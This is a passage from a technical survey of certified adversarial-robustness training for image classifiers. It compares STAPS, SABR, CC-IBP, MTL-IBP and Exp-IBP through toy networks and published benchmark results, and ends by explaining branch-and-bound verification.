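| TAPS | 1.5 | −0.5 |
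| STAPS | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| True maximum | −0.5 | −0.5 |

In network A, all the looseness comes from treating z₁ and z₂ as independent at the split, so only the smaller box reduces it. In network B, the latent attack removes all the looseness.

STAPS also has two attacks that can fail. In network B, the small box gives a latent box with z₁ in [0, 2] and z₂ in [0, 1]. If the latent attack starts at a point where z₂ is larger than z₁, it moves to the corner (0, 1) and stops, because every small change from there lowers d. At that corner, d = −1.5 and the loss is 0.201, less than half the true worst-case loss of 0.474. With a uniformly random start, this happens a quarter of the time, even though the attack on the input found the worst image.

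Mao and colleagues offer some direct evidence that STAPS changes how regularization is distributed. In networks trained with different methods, they measured how far the interval bounds exceeded the latent attack's values in the last layers. A large gap means that training did little to keep the intervals in those layers tight. The gap was much smaller for SABR-trained networks than for TAPS-trained ones, and it was especially large for STAPS-trained ones. This supports the claim that SABR regularizes the later layers more strongly. The measurement doesn't cover the early layers, so the claim that SABR regularizes those too little still depends on the theory of box growth.

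STAPS mostly kept SABR's box sizes. Mao and colleagues used a larger box only on TinyImageNet, with λ = 0.6 instead of 0.4. The classifier had one ReLU layer in every setting except TinyImageNet, where it had two.

STAPS also helped most on TinyImageNet. It reached 22.16% certified accuracy, compared with 20.46% for SABR and 20.82% for TAPS, and its natural accuracy was slightly higher than either. Training took 10 days, but a version with one ReLU layer in the classifier reached 22.04% certified accuracy after four days.

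On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, STAPS had 62.98% certified accuracy in the main comparison and SABR had 62.84%. STAPS averaged 62.72% over three runs, so the two are indistinguishable at this radius. But STAPS was clearly better than TAPS, with 4.7 points more natural accuracy. It also trained in 13 hours instead of 39, because using a small input box gave it most of the benefit that TAPS had to attack five layers to get.

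## Weighted combinations of adversarial and interval-bound losses (CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP)

SABR shrinks the input box, and TAPS and STAPS move the attack into the hidden layers. A much simpler way to get a loss between the adversarial and IBP losses is to compute the attack and the interval bound on the input image and average them. In *Expressive Losses*, De Palma and colleagues tried three such weighted averages, CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP, which roughly matched or beat the published results of the more elaborate methods. They concluded that how the two are mixed matters little, as long as one parameter can move the loss all the way from the adversarial loss to the IBP loss.

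### Earlier mixtures

To stabilize IBP training, Gowal and colleagues (2018) averaged the IBP loss with the ordinary loss on the clean image, raising the weight of the IBP loss from 0 to 0.5 as ε grew. Strictly, this average is already unsound, because it can fall below the worst-case loss when the interval bounds are nearly exact. The IBP loss is then close to the worst-case loss, and the clean loss is lower.

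Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, kept the clean loss and also mixed two kinds of bound. Their method, CROWN-IBP, bounds each logit difference once with plain intervals and once with a tighter linear relaxation. It then trains on

(1 − β) · (interval bound) + β · (tighter bound),

where β can fall from 1 to 0 while ε grows. An average of two valid upper bounds is still a valid upper bound, so this part of the loss stays sound for every β.

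The schedule addresses two problems. Interval bounds are very loose early in training, and pure IBP training often diverged. Linear relaxations are tighter at the start but seemed to over-regularize later. Zhang and colleagues trained a small MNIST network while raising ε from 0 to 0.3. With a linear relaxation alone, the weights of the second convolutional layer began to shrink at about ε = 0.2, and the share of images without a proof rose. With CROWN-IBP, the weights kept growing and the share without a proof did not rise much. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CROWN-IBP left 46.03% of test images without a proof, compared with 55.88% for IBP.

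Jiameng Fan and Wenchao Li replaced the clean loss with an adversarial loss in *Adversarial Training and Provable Robustness*. Their method, AdvIBP, combines a one-step attack with the IBP loss, which are the same two ingredients that De Palma and colleagues later used. But Fan and Li rejected a fixed weighted sum, arguing that it makes sense only if the two objectives don't compete. AdvIBP instead compares the gradients of the two losses and sets the weights accordingly:

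- If the gradients broadly agree (their inner product is positive), the weights change along the line that bisects the angle between them, which should lower both losses.
- If the gradients conflict, one loss gets priority, and AdvIBP removes the part of its gradient that would raise the other loss.

AdvIBP prioritizes the adversarial loss when the attack is close to a local maximum, and the IBP loss otherwise. The test for closeness becomes stricter during training, so the IBP loss mostly has priority towards the end. AdvIBP computes the weights from running averages of earlier gradients, because weights that depend on the current batch would bias the update.

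AdvIBP lowered the share of images without a proof by 9.1% to 31.9% compared with a sum of the two losses with equal fixed weights. Fan and Li tried no other fixed weights, so this doesn't show that AdvIBP would beat a sum with well-chosen weights. AdvIBP was slow to train. After a first round of training, it froze the layers one at a time, much like COLT, and spent 3,200 epochs on each for CIFAR-10. The largest network took about six days on four graphics cards.

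De Palma and colleagues' IBP-R attacks an enlarged region and penalizes unstable ReLUs. For an unstable ReLU with input interval [l, u], the penalty is proportional to −l · u, as in COLT. Half this product is the area of the triangle that encloses the ReLU's graph over that interval. Many branch-and-bound verifiers relax ReLUs to this triangle, so smaller triangles give them tighter bounds. De Palma and colleagues also tried leaving out the penalty for images on which the attack succeeds, since no verifier could prove those robust. At 8/255 this raised natural accuracy from 51.43% to 52.74% and lowered certified accuracy from 27.87% to 27.55%. At 2/255 it made no real difference.

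IBP-R uses interval bounds only in the penalty, so no choice of settings turns it into IBP training. This may be why it works well at 2/255 but falls far behind plain IBP at 8/255. Network size is another possible reason, because the IBP-R networks had 2.1 million parameters and the CNN7 in the comparison had 17.2 million.

### Expressive losses

De Palma and colleagues call a family of losses L_α, with α between 0 and 1, expressive if it meets four conditions:

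1. L_α is never below the adversarial loss and never above the IBP loss.
2. L_α changes continuously with α and never falls as α rises.
3. At α = 0, it equals the adversarial loss.
4. At α = 1, it equals the IBP loss.

The first condition follows from the other three, because a function that never decreases must stay between its end values. Another incomplete verifier could also provide the upper end, but all the losses here use IBP. De Palma and colleagues call α the over-approximation coefficient.

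The definition of an expressive loss doesn't include the worst-case loss. For most values of α, an expressive loss can be above the worst-case loss on one image and below it on another. The parameter α is meant to set how strongly training favours networks that are easy to verify. If α is too close to 0, even a complete verifier can't handle the network, while a value close to 1 lets verifiers that need little compute work well but lowers natural accuracy. A less precise verifier therefore needs a larger α.

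### Three ways to average

For one training image, let aᵢ be the logit difference dᵢ at the attacked image, and let uᵢ be the interval upper bound on dᵢ over the full box. Write a and u for the lists of these values over all wrong classes, and L for the cross-entropy, L(d) = ln(1 + Σ e^dᵢ). The adversarial loss is then L(a) and the IBP loss is L(u). The three methods average at different points of the calculation:

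- CC-IBP (convex combination) averages the logit differences: L((1 − α)a + αu).
- MTL-IBP (multi-task learning) averages the losses: (1 − α)L(a) + αL(u).
- Exp-IBP averages the logarithms of the losses, which gives the product L(a)^(1−α) · L(u)^α.

On toy network A, a successful attack gives a = −0.5, and the interval bound is u = 1.5. With α = 0.25, CC-IBP combines these into 0.75 · (−0.5) + 0.25 · 1.5 = 0, so its loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.693. The last column of the table covers an attack that starts where both ReLUs are off and never moves, so a stays at −2.5.

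| Loss on toy network A, α = 0.25 | Attack succeeds | Attack gets stuck |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial loss | 0.474 | 0.079 |
| Exp-IBP | 0.653 | 0.170 |
| CC-IBP | 0.693 | 0.201 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.781 | 0.485 |
| IBP loss | 1.701 | 1.701 |
| Worst-case loss | 0.474 | 0.474 |

A failed attack lowers these losses less than it lowers SABR's, which drops to 0.079 from the same starting point when λ = 0.25. The weighted losses include a bound on the full box wherever the attack ends. Even so, only MTL-IBP stays above the worst-case loss in the last column.

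All three families are expressive as long as the attack stays in the box, because then aᵢ ≤ uᵢ for every wrong class. In CC-IBP, each mixed logit difference increases linearly from aᵢ to uᵢ as α grows, and the cross-entropy increases with it. For the other two, L(a) ≤ L(u). MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of these two losses and Exp-IBP takes a weighted average of their logarithms, so both combined losses increase from L(a) to L(u) as α grows. Exp-IBP also requires the losses to be positive, which cross-entropy always is.

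For the same α, MTL-IBP is never below either of the others. The comparison with CC-IBP uses the fact that cross-entropy is a convex function of the logit differences. Its graph curves upwards, so a straight line between two points on the graph never runs below it. CC-IBP takes the height of the graph at a point between a and u, and MTL-IBP takes the height of the line there:

L((1 − α)a + αu) ≤ (1 − α)L(a) + αL(u).

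For Exp-IBP, the logarithm is concave, so the inequality points the other way:

(1 − α) ln L(a) + α ln L(u) ≤ ln[(1 − α)L(a) + αL(u)].

Applying the exponential function to both sides turns the left side into the Exp-IBP loss and the right side into the MTL-IBP loss.

The Exp-IBP loss can be smaller or larger than the CC-IBP loss. With a single wrong class, it is never larger, because the logarithm of ln(1 + e^d) is a concave function of d. With two wrong classes, it can be larger. For example, if a = (−5, 2), u = (0, 2) and α = 0.5, the Exp-IBP loss is 2.18 and the CC-IBP loss is 2.14.

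### How SABR fits the definition

SABR is also expressive, with λ in the role of α. For a fixed attack point, its loss has the required values at λ = 0 and λ = 1 and never decreases as λ increases. The loss is also continuous in λ, because the edges of the small box are computed from the image and the attack point using sums, minima and maxima, and interval propagation through a ReLU network also uses only continuous operations. The version of SABR with ReLU shrinking is not expressive.

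When the attack on toy network A succeeds, SABR and CC-IBP give the same loss for λ = α. SABR's upper bound on d is 2λ − 0.5, and the mixed logit difference in CC-IBP is −0.5 · (1 − α) + 1.5α = 2α − 0.5.

Toy network B shows that this is a coincidence. Its logit difference is d = ReLU(z₁ − z₂) + ReLU(z₂ − z₁) − 2.5, and the attack again ends at (1, 1). With λ = 0.25, both inputs of SABR's small box range over [0.5, 1], so z₁ lies in [1, 2] and z₂ in [0, 0.5]. The difference z₂ − z₁ is always negative, so the second ReLU outputs 0. SABR's bound is therefore −0.5, the true maximum, and stays there for λ up to 1/3. CC-IBP's bound is already 0 at α = 0.25, because it gives a weight of 0.25 to the bound over the full box, where both ReLUs are unstable.

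SABR's bound rises slowly while its box is too small to make many ReLUs unstable, whereas CC-IBP's mixed value rises in proportion to α. CC-IBP's gradient also always depends partly on the interval bounds over the full box, while SABR's depends only on the bounds over its small box.

### Easy and hard classes

The losses also differ in how they treat wrong classes that the attack can hardly reach. Written out for cross-entropy, CC-IBP and MTL-IBP are

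CC-IBP: ln[ 1 + Σ (e^aᵢ)^(1−α) · (e^uᵢ)^α ]

MTL-IBP: ln[ (1 + Σ e^aᵢ)^(1−α) · (1 + Σ e^uᵢ)^α ]

CC-IBP multiplies the attack result for each class by the bound for the same class. If the attack is far from making the network predict class i, e^aᵢ is tiny and the bound for that class adds little to the loss. MTL-IBP sums the bounds separately, so a loose bound counts in full even if the attack makes no progress towards that class.

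Suppose the image shows a cat, and the interval bound on the logit difference is 2 for both "dog" and "truck". The attack raises the dog's logit difference to −0.5 but the truck's only to −8. With α = 0.25, the gradient of the CC-IBP loss is 0.13 with respect to the dog's bound and 0.0005 with respect to the truck's. For MTL-IBP, both gradients are 0.12. CC-IBP therefore tightens almost only the dog's bound, while MTL-IBP tightens both equally.

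De Palma and colleagues conclude that MTL-IBP leans more towards verifiability, which fits its higher loss. This isn't obviously an advantage. The verifier also has to rule out trucks, but if the true margin is wide, a precise verifier can probably do so even when the network's bounds are fairly loose.

Exp-IBP shifts the balance for whole images instead of single classes. Its gradient is a weighted sum of the adversarial and IBP gradients, and the ratio of the two weights is

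(1 − α)/α · L(u)/L(a).

In MTL-IBP, the ratio of the adversarial gradient's weight to the IBP gradient's weight is (1 − α)/α. On toy network A with α = 0.25, the ratio is 3 in MTL-IBP and 10.8 in Exp-IBP. So the looser the bounds are, the more Exp-IBP relies on the attack. TAPS weights its gradients in nearly the same way as Exp-IBP, because it multiplies its own loss by the IBP loss. Its ratio is the Exp-IBP ratio with the TAPS loss in place of L(a) and w in place of (1 − α)/α, so the default w = 5 corresponds to α = 1/6.

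### Choosing α

Gowal and colleagues changed their weights during the ramp-up, but De Palma and colleagues keep α constant and tune it for each benchmark. ImageNet64 in the table consists of ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, with 1,000 classes.

| Benchmark | CC-IBP | MTL-IBP | Exp-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | not tested |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.08 | not tested |
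| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.095 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Even with an α of 0.004, the IBP loss can dominate the adversarial loss, because interval bounds can be enormous. The rough estimate for the PGD-trained CNN7 at 2/255 gave an output radius of about 43,000. The IBP loss of such a network would be of the same size, and 0.4% of it is still about 170, far more than any normal adversarial loss. A tiny α is enough to keep the intervals from exploding, but once they are under control, making them really tight barely lowers the total loss. The size of the bounds also explains why MTL-IBP often needs a smaller α than CC-IBP, since its loss contains α times the full bound for every class, including those the attack can't reach.

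At 8/255, the best trade-offs between natural and certified accuracy were near α = 0.5 for all three losses. At 2/255, they were near 0.01 for CC-IBP and between 0.001 and 0.01 for MTL-IBP, while Exp-IBP worked well only in a narrow range around 0.1. Natural accuracy fell steadily as α rose, but certified accuracy under a strong verifier sometimes rose and then fell, so α needs tuning. De Palma and colleagues tuned it by hand, choosing the order of magnitude first and then the leading digit, and tuned the ℓ1 penalty the same way. As in most earlier work, they tuned on the evaluation images, so the published accuracies are slightly optimistic.

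### One-step attacks and training time

Except on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the training attack is a single randomly started FGSM step of ten times ε. De Palma and colleagues compared this attack with eight PGD steps and with no attack at all, in which case the clean image takes the place of the attacked one. These are the results for CC-IBP on CIFAR-10:

| Attack in training | Natural, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Natural, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
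|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.12% | 38.80% | 57.95% | 33.21% |
| One step | 80.22% | 62.94% | 53.71% | 35.27% |
| Eight steps | 80.09% | 63.78% | 53.12% | 35.17% |

At 2/255, leaving out the attack lowered certified accuracy by about 25 points, even though De Palma and colleagues raised α to 0.05 for that run to make verification easier. A single attack step gives most of the benefit, as in the SABR ablation. At 8/255, the attack matters much less because the IBP loss has half the weight. MTL-IBP behaved the same way at both radii.

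One-step adversarial training can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to resist the one-step attack but not stronger ones. A common remedy is a shorter step of 1.25ε. With CC-IBP, the shorter step raised natural accuracy by 0.7 points at ε = 2/255 and 1.0 point at ε = 8/255, but lowered certified accuracy by 0.4 and 0.5 points, respectively. The longer step had not caused catastrophic overfitting, and De Palma and colleagues suspect that the interval bounds prevent it.

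The three losses take almost the same time to train, since they differ only in how they combine the same quantities. At 2/255 on a Titan V graphics card, CC-IBP took 2.6 hours without an attack, 3.0 hours with a one-step attack and 4.9 hours with an eight-step attack. Training on TinyImageNet took about 18 hours, compared with the 57 hours that Müller and colleagues reported for SABR on a different graphics card.

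The implementation uses the attacked images' batch normalization statistics to compute both the adversarial logit differences and the interval bounds. The two quantities therefore come from the same network, which the inequality aᵢ ≤ uᵢ requires.

### The enlarged attack radius at 2/255

For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, De Palma and colleagues let the attack move each pixel by up to 4.2/255, the radius they had used in IBP-R, while the interval bounds still cover only 2/255. They introduced the larger radius to give the attack more influence, as ReLU shrinking does in SABR. But the attack can return an image outside the allowed region, and the proofs of expressivity assume that it stays inside.

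On toy network A, the largest value of d within a radius r is 2r − 2.5. At r = 1.5, the attack can reach d = 0.5 instead of −0.5. The loss at α = 0 rises from 0.474 to 0.974, which is well above the worst-case loss for the region that the verifier will check, so the lower end of the family is no longer a lower bound on that loss.

At the ratio of 2.1 that De Palma and colleagues use, the attack can reach d = 1.7, which is above the interval bound of 1.5. The loss is 1.868 at α = 0 and 1.701 at α = 1, so raising α now lowers the loss. This violates the second condition of the definition, and also the first and third if the adversarial loss refers to the original region.

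A reversal is probably rare in the real networks. Their interval bounds at 2/255 are so loose that intervals alone certify none of the CIFAR-10 test images, which leaves a large gap between the adversarial loss and the interval-bound loss. The combined loss probably still rises with α, but it starts from the adversarial loss at 4.2/255. Even so, the CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP networks with the published results at 2/255 were trained with losses that only loosely follow the definition.

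Using the larger radius still makes sense because a network that resists attacks at 4.2/255 has a wide margin at 2/255, so verification can succeed with looser bounds.

### Does the form of the loss matter?

If expressivity matters more than the form of the loss, SABR should perform about as well as the three weighted losses with the same tuning. De Palma and colleagues tested this on the two largest datasets. They gave SABR the CC-IBP settings and set its λ equal to CC-IBP's α.

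| Loss | Natural, TinyImageNet | Certified, TinyImageNet | Natural, ImageNet64 | Certified, ImageNet64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-IBP | 38.61% | 26.39% | 19.62% | 11.87% |
| MTL-IBP | 37.56% | 26.09% | 20.15% | 12.13% |
| Exp-IBP | 38.71% | 26.18% | 22.73% | 13.30% |
| SABR, retuned | 38.68% | 25.85% | 20.33% | 12.39% |
| SABR, Müller and colleagues | 28.85% | 20.46% | not reported | not reported |

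On TinyImageNet, retuning raised SABR's natural accuracy by 9.8 points and its certified accuracy by 5.4 points. The four tuned losses differ by at most 1.2 points in natural accuracy and 0.5 points in certified accuracy. This is strong evidence that their settings matter far more than which of the four is used. SABR's earlier disadvantage on this dataset came from a box 40 times too large, an ℓ1 penalty 50 times too small, or both.

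Exp-IBP does especially well on ImageNet64, but the comparison favours it. Verification is so slow on this dataset that De Palma and colleagues ran branch and bound only on networks with α of at least 0.05. At the same α, Exp-IBP has a lower loss than MTL-IBP and so regularizes less. The other losses might have matched its results with smaller values of α.

The results on CIFAR-10 are similar. When De Palma and colleagues chose α on held-out training images at 2/255, certified accuracy was 63.70% for CC-IBP and 63.33% for both MTL-IBP and SABR, and natural accuracy differed by 0.7 points. In repeated runs of CC-IBP at 8/255, certified accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.29 points, so gaps this small are weak evidence that one loss is better than another. At 8/255, changing α had a larger effect than changing the loss. With α = 0.5, the three weighted losses differed by at most 0.7 points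 in both natural and certified accuracy. But lowering α to 0.3 in MTL-IBP raised natural accuracy from 53.35% to 57.15% and lowered certified accuracy from 35.44% to 33.84%.

The form of a loss does affect how easy it is to tune. Exp-IBP reached 61.65% certified accuracy at 2/255, about two points less than CC-IBP, though its natural accuracy was half a point higher. A loss that works well only in a narrow range of values is harder to tune in practice, even if a perfect search would find the best value.

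The evidence that expressivity itself helps is weaker. STAPS isn't expressive, because it has no single parameter that runs continuously from the adversarial loss to the IBP loss. Yet on CIFAR-10 it reached 79.76% natural and 62.98% certified accuracy at 2/255, and 52.82% and 34.65% at 8/255, all within about a point of CC-IBP. So expressivity doesn't seem necessary for good results on that dataset. The gap is much larger on TinyImageNet, but STAPS wasn't retuned there, and retuning helped SABR a lot.

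There is also little reason to think that expressivity is sufficient. The loss max(L(a), α · L(u)) also meets all four conditions, but it trains on the attack alone for some images and on the interval bound alone for others, switching abruptly between them. De Palma and colleagues did not test a loss this crude. The four losses they tested all change gradually and used the same training recipe.

The training procedure can easily matter more than the loss. Fan and Li's equal-weight baseline uses the same loss as MTL-IBP at α = 0.5, up to a constant factor. Trained layer by layer, it reached 26.22% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with interval bounds as the verifier. MTL-IBP reached 34.64% with the same α and kind of verifier. De Palma and colleagues attribute the difference to Fan and Li's layer-by-layer training and to the initialization and penalties of Shi and colleagues, which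 Fan and Li didn't use. With De Palma and colleagues' training procedure, the fixed weights also beat AdvIBP's automatic weights, which had reached 33.43%.

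## Whether a closer estimate of the worst-case loss trains a better network

SABR and TAPS are based on the hypothesis that a training loss closer to the true worst-case loss produces a better network. Müller and colleagues describe the main challenge of certified training as estimating the worst-case loss precisely while keeping the optimization problem solvable by training. Mao and colleagues set the same goal for TAPS and add that the estimate's error should vary little from image to image. The success of CC-IBP and MTL-IBP casts some doubt on the hypothesis, because they average an attack and an interval bound without trying to match the true value. Two studies that measured the errors directly reached opposite conclusions.

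### Comparison with exact worst cases

Mao and colleagues computed exact worst cases with mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which optimizes a linear function under linear constraints when some variables must be whole numbers. ReLU networks fit this format because each ReLU switches between two linear functions. For a ReLU with input z in [l, u] and output v, the standard encoding adds a variable s that is either 0 or 1, and requires

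v ≥ 0, v ≥ z, v ≤ u · s, v ≤ z − l · (1 − s).

Setting s = 1 forces v = z, and setting s = 0 forces v = 0. The solver then searches for the allowed image with the largest logit difference. Each unstable ReLU can double the number of cases, so this method works only for small networks.

For their main comparison, Mao and colleagues used a three-layer CNN3 that they had trained with TAPS on MNIST. For every test image, they compared the exact maximum of the largest logit difference with four estimates: the interval bound, SABR with λ = 0.4, TAPS, and a PGD attack with 50 steps and three restarts. A positive error means the estimate is too high. On toy network A, for example, the exact value is −0.5, so the interval bound of 1.5 has an error of 2. SABR with λ = 0.4 has an error of 0.8 if its attack succeeds. PGD has an error of 0 if it succeeds and −2 if it gets stuck.

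SABR's mean error was about a sixth of the interval bound's, and TAPS's was about a fifth of SABR's. TAPS also had the smallest mean absolute error and variance. Mao and colleagues found the same pattern on networks trained with other methods. Among the CNN3 networks, TAPS had the highest natural and certified accuracy, followed by SABR and then IBP.

This ranking fits the hypothesis well, but the three methods differ in more than precision. Mao and colleagues measured the error of the TAPS estimate, whereas TAPS networks train on that estimate multiplied by the IBP loss, the least precise of the three.

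The mean error is also a poor measure for SABR, because errors of opposite sign cancel. As λ rises, the estimate moves continuously from never too high to never too low, so some λ must give a mean error of zero, even if the estimate is far off on most images. The fivefold advantage of TAPS over SABR depends on the choice of λ = 0.4. Errors don't cancel in the mean absolute error, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the ratios.

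The accuracy ranking doesn't hold on the larger CNN7. In the main experiments of the TAPS paper, TAPS had lower natural accuracy than SABR on all five benchmarks. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it was 4.2 points lower in natural accuracy and 1.3 points lower in certified accuracy. TAPS may estimate the worst-case loss less precisely than SABR on CNN7, but nobody can check, because computing the exact value is infeasible for a network of that size.

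### Branch and bound as a substitute for the exact loss

De Palma and colleagues tested the hypothesis on CNN7. They trained on 80% of the CIFAR-10 training images and kept the other 20% for validation. For each of CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and SABR, they tried five values of α (λ for SABR) at each of the two usual radii, for a total of 30 networks.

In place of the worst-case loss, they computed the cross-entropy from upper bounds on the logit differences, running branch and bound for 15 seconds on each difference. A verifier normally stops once it proves that a logit difference stays negative, but they kept it running to tighten the bound. With nine wrong classes, this takes up to 135 seconds per image, or almost four hours per network for the 100 validation images they used.

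They then compared this branch-and-bound loss with each network's own training loss. They defined the best network as the one with the lowest sum of ordinary loss and branch-and-bound loss. If the hypothesis were right, the best network should also have the smallest error in approximating the branch-and-bound loss, but this was true in only one of the six cases. The best networks' training losses were above the branch-and-bound loss at 2/255 and below it at 8/255.

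De Palma and colleagues also retrained with the selected values on the full training set and evaluated the networks on the test images:

| Method and radius | α with lowest loss sum | Natural | Certified | α with smallest error | Natural | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-IBP, 2/255 | 0.01 | 79.95% | 63.70% | 0.003 | 81.93% | 61.12% |
| MTL-IBP, 2/255 | 0.007 | 79.26% | 63.33% | 0.003 | 79.86% | 62.43% |
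| SABR, 2/255 | 0.01 | 79.69% | 63.33% | 0.003 | 81.48% | 60.01% |
| CC-IBP, 8/255 | 0.5 | 53.62% | 35.11% | 0.7 | 51.45% | 35.29% |
| MTL-IBP, 8/255 | 0.3 | 57.15% | 33.84% | 0.3 | 57.15% | 33.84% |
| SABR, 8/255 | 0.4 | 57.23% | 33.47% | 0.7 | 51.95% | 35.01% |

At 2/255, the value with the smallest error lost between 0.9 and 3.3 points of certified accuracy. This is decent evidence that a closer estimate of the worst-case loss doesn't reliably improve certified accuracy.

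### How far the substitute can mislead

The branch-and-bound loss is an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so it can exceed the true value. At 2/255, the best training losses were above this bound, so they must also be above the true worst-case loss. De Palma and colleagues therefore base their conclusion on this radius rather than the other.

At 8/255, a training loss below the branch-and-bound loss could still be above the true worst-case loss. For example, if the true loss is 1.7, branch and bound gives 1.9 and the training loss is 1.75, then the training loss appears to be 0.15 too low when it is 0.05 too high. The claim that underestimates do better at 8/255 is therefore much less certain.

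Even at 2/255, the study doesn't quite prove that networks did worse when their training loss was closer to the true worst-case loss. The gap between the branch-and-bound loss and the true loss varies between networks, and is probably larger for small α because those networks are harder to verify. The networks with the smallest measured errors may therefore have considerably larger true errors.

The range of tested values is another weakness at 8/255. De Palma and colleagues tried α from 0.3 to 0.7, and each method's smallest error was at one end of this range (0.7 for CC-IBP and SABR, 0.3 for MTL-IBP), so values outside it may give a smaller error. At 2/255, the smallest errors were inside the range.

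The enlarged attack radius of 4.2/255 that CC-IBP and MTL-IBP use at 2/255 is a confounder, because part of the overestimate comes from training against larger perturbations. The good results from a loss above the worst case at 2/255 may therefore be better evidence of the benefit of a safety margin than of the right size of the approximation error.

For the SABR networks in the table, De Palma and colleagues used the enlarged radius for the whole loss. With λ = 0.01, the small box has a radius of only 0.042/255. If the attack raises a pixel by the full 4.2/255, the pixel's interval runs from 4.116/255 to 4.2/255 above its original value. That is more than twice the perturbation the verifier has to consider, so the box can lie entirely outside the region it is supposed to represent. Yet this version of SABR scored about half a point higher than the original in both accuracies. De Palma and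 colleagues take this as evidence against the original explanation of SABR, that the small box captures the worst inputs of the allowed region. Keeping the box inside the region clearly wasn't essential, though the retuning makes it hard to say how much the larger radius helped.

### What counts as a better network

The results also depend on how one weighs natural against certified accuracy. In the five cases where the two selection rules gave different values, selecting by the lowest loss sum always led to the higher sum of natural and certified accuracy. The difference ranged from 0.3 points for MTL-IBP at 2/255, which could easily be noise, to 3.7 points for SABR at 8/255.

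But at 8/255, someone who cares only about certified accuracy would choose SABR's smallest-error value, which gave 1.5 points more certified accuracy but 5.3 points less natural accuracy. CC-IBP also gained 0.2 points of certified accuracy, though this is within the normal variation between repeated runs.

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, point out that the field has no agreed criterion for tuning. Some researchers tuned for certified accuracy alone and others for the sum of natural and certified accuracy, while most didn't disclose what they tuned for. Kaulen and colleagues propose comparing Pareto fronts instead, which are the sets of results where neither accuracy can improve without lowering the other.

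By this standard, neither network is better in any of the five pairs, because one always has higher natural accuracy and the other higher certified accuracy. Changing α moves a method along this trade-off, and the point with the smallest estimation error doesn't seem to be special. This is evidence against the hypothesis that the closest estimate trains a better network than neighbouring ones, but it doesn't show that close estimates are harmful.

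### Closeness, ease of optimization and verifiability

The two studies are easier to reconcile if we separate three properties of a training loss: how close it is to the worst-case loss, how easily gradient descent can lower it, and how strongly it pushes the network towards being verifiable. The hypothesis concerns only closeness, although Müller et al. and Mao et al. both recognized that optimization matters too.

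Tighter convex relaxations give a closer bound on the worst-case loss, but that bound can be harder to lower in training. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still describes methods with tighter relaxations as consistently worse than IBP training, although loss smoothing has produced at least one small exception. TAPS had a similar problem at 8/255 when the attack covered more layers.

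Verifiability is a separate matter, and even a perfect optimizer wouldn't provide it. Consider toy network C:

d = 2 · ReLU(x₁) − 2.5

With the same input (0, 0) and ε = 1, the largest d is −0.5 for both toy network A and network C, and both have d = −2.5 at the clean input. Interval bounds can certify C but not A, because the bound for C is exact, since its only ReLU has an output in [0, 1], while the bound for A is 1.5.

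| Loss, successful attack | Network A | Network C |
|---|---|---|
| Clean loss | 0.079 | 0.079 |
| Worst-case loss | 0.474 | 0.474 |
| CC-IBP loss, α = 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.474 |
| IBP loss | 1.701 | 0.474 |

Training on the exact worst-case loss would not favour network C over network A. Training with CC-IBP does, because CC-IBP overestimates the worst-case loss of A by 0.219. This error pushes training towards networks that can be verified. An exact loss would train only for robustness, so whether the network could also be certified would be a matter of chance.

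The closest practical example is the MNIST network that Mao and colleagues trained on the TAPS loss alone. Its adversarial accuracy was half a point higher than that of the network trained on the usual product of the TAPS and IBP losses, so it may well have been just as robust, but the verifier could certify only a small share of the images.

The toy networks also show why it matters which network the error is measured on. If CC-IBP training replaces network A with network C, the error falls from 0.219 to zero. The loss ends up exact because its earlier error led training to network C. Plain IBP training has this effect on a large scale. At 8/255, IBP-trained networks have nearly exact bounds, yet their natural accuracy is still lower than that of SABR-trained networks. Mao and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing all the estimates on the same network, whereas De Palma and colleagues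 measured each loss on the network it had trained. A small error measured in the latter way can mean either that the loss is precise or that training has made the network simple enough for a crude loss to become precise.

Some more recent work emphasizes expressivity, the range of trade-offs a loss makes available. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), for example, describes it as crucial to performance. Expressivity fits the results above better than closeness does, because it allows the amount of error in the estimate to be tuned, but it doesn't determine how much error is right.

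That amount depends on the verifier. De Palma and colleagues compared training losses with bounds on the finished networks. They found the best trade-offs where the training loss was below the loss computed from interval and CROWN bounds, both of which take little computation. These bounds alone therefore could not fully verify the networks, and branch and bound had to close the remaining gap.

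## Why certifying these networks needs expensive verifiers

The best CC-IBP network that De Palma and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 has a certified accuracy of 63.78%, but interval bounds alone certify none of the test images. The proofs come from branch and bound, which can take many minutes for one image, while interval bounds take about as long as two forward passes. Networks trained with mixed losses are therefore useful to someone who needs certificates only if the extra computation is feasible. In the TAPS paper, Mao and colleagues credit recent advances in verification with making it practical.

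### How branch and bound works

To certify an image, a verifier has to show that the logit difference dᵢ stays negative over the whole box for every wrong class i. Branch and bound does this as follows:

1. Compute an upper bound on dᵢ with an incomplete verifier. If the bound is negative, this case is closed.
2. Run an attack. If it finds an allowed image with a positive dᵢ, the network isn't robust and the search ends.
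3. Otherwise, pick an unstable ReLU and split the case in two. One new case covers the perturbations for which the ReLU is on, and the other covers those for which it is off.
4. Return to step 1 for both new cases.

The proof is complete when the verifier has ruled out every wrong class in every case. Splitting helps because a ReLU is linear once it is fixed on or off, so the verifier no longer has to approximate it. A verifier could split the input box instead, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and halving the range of one usually changes very little.

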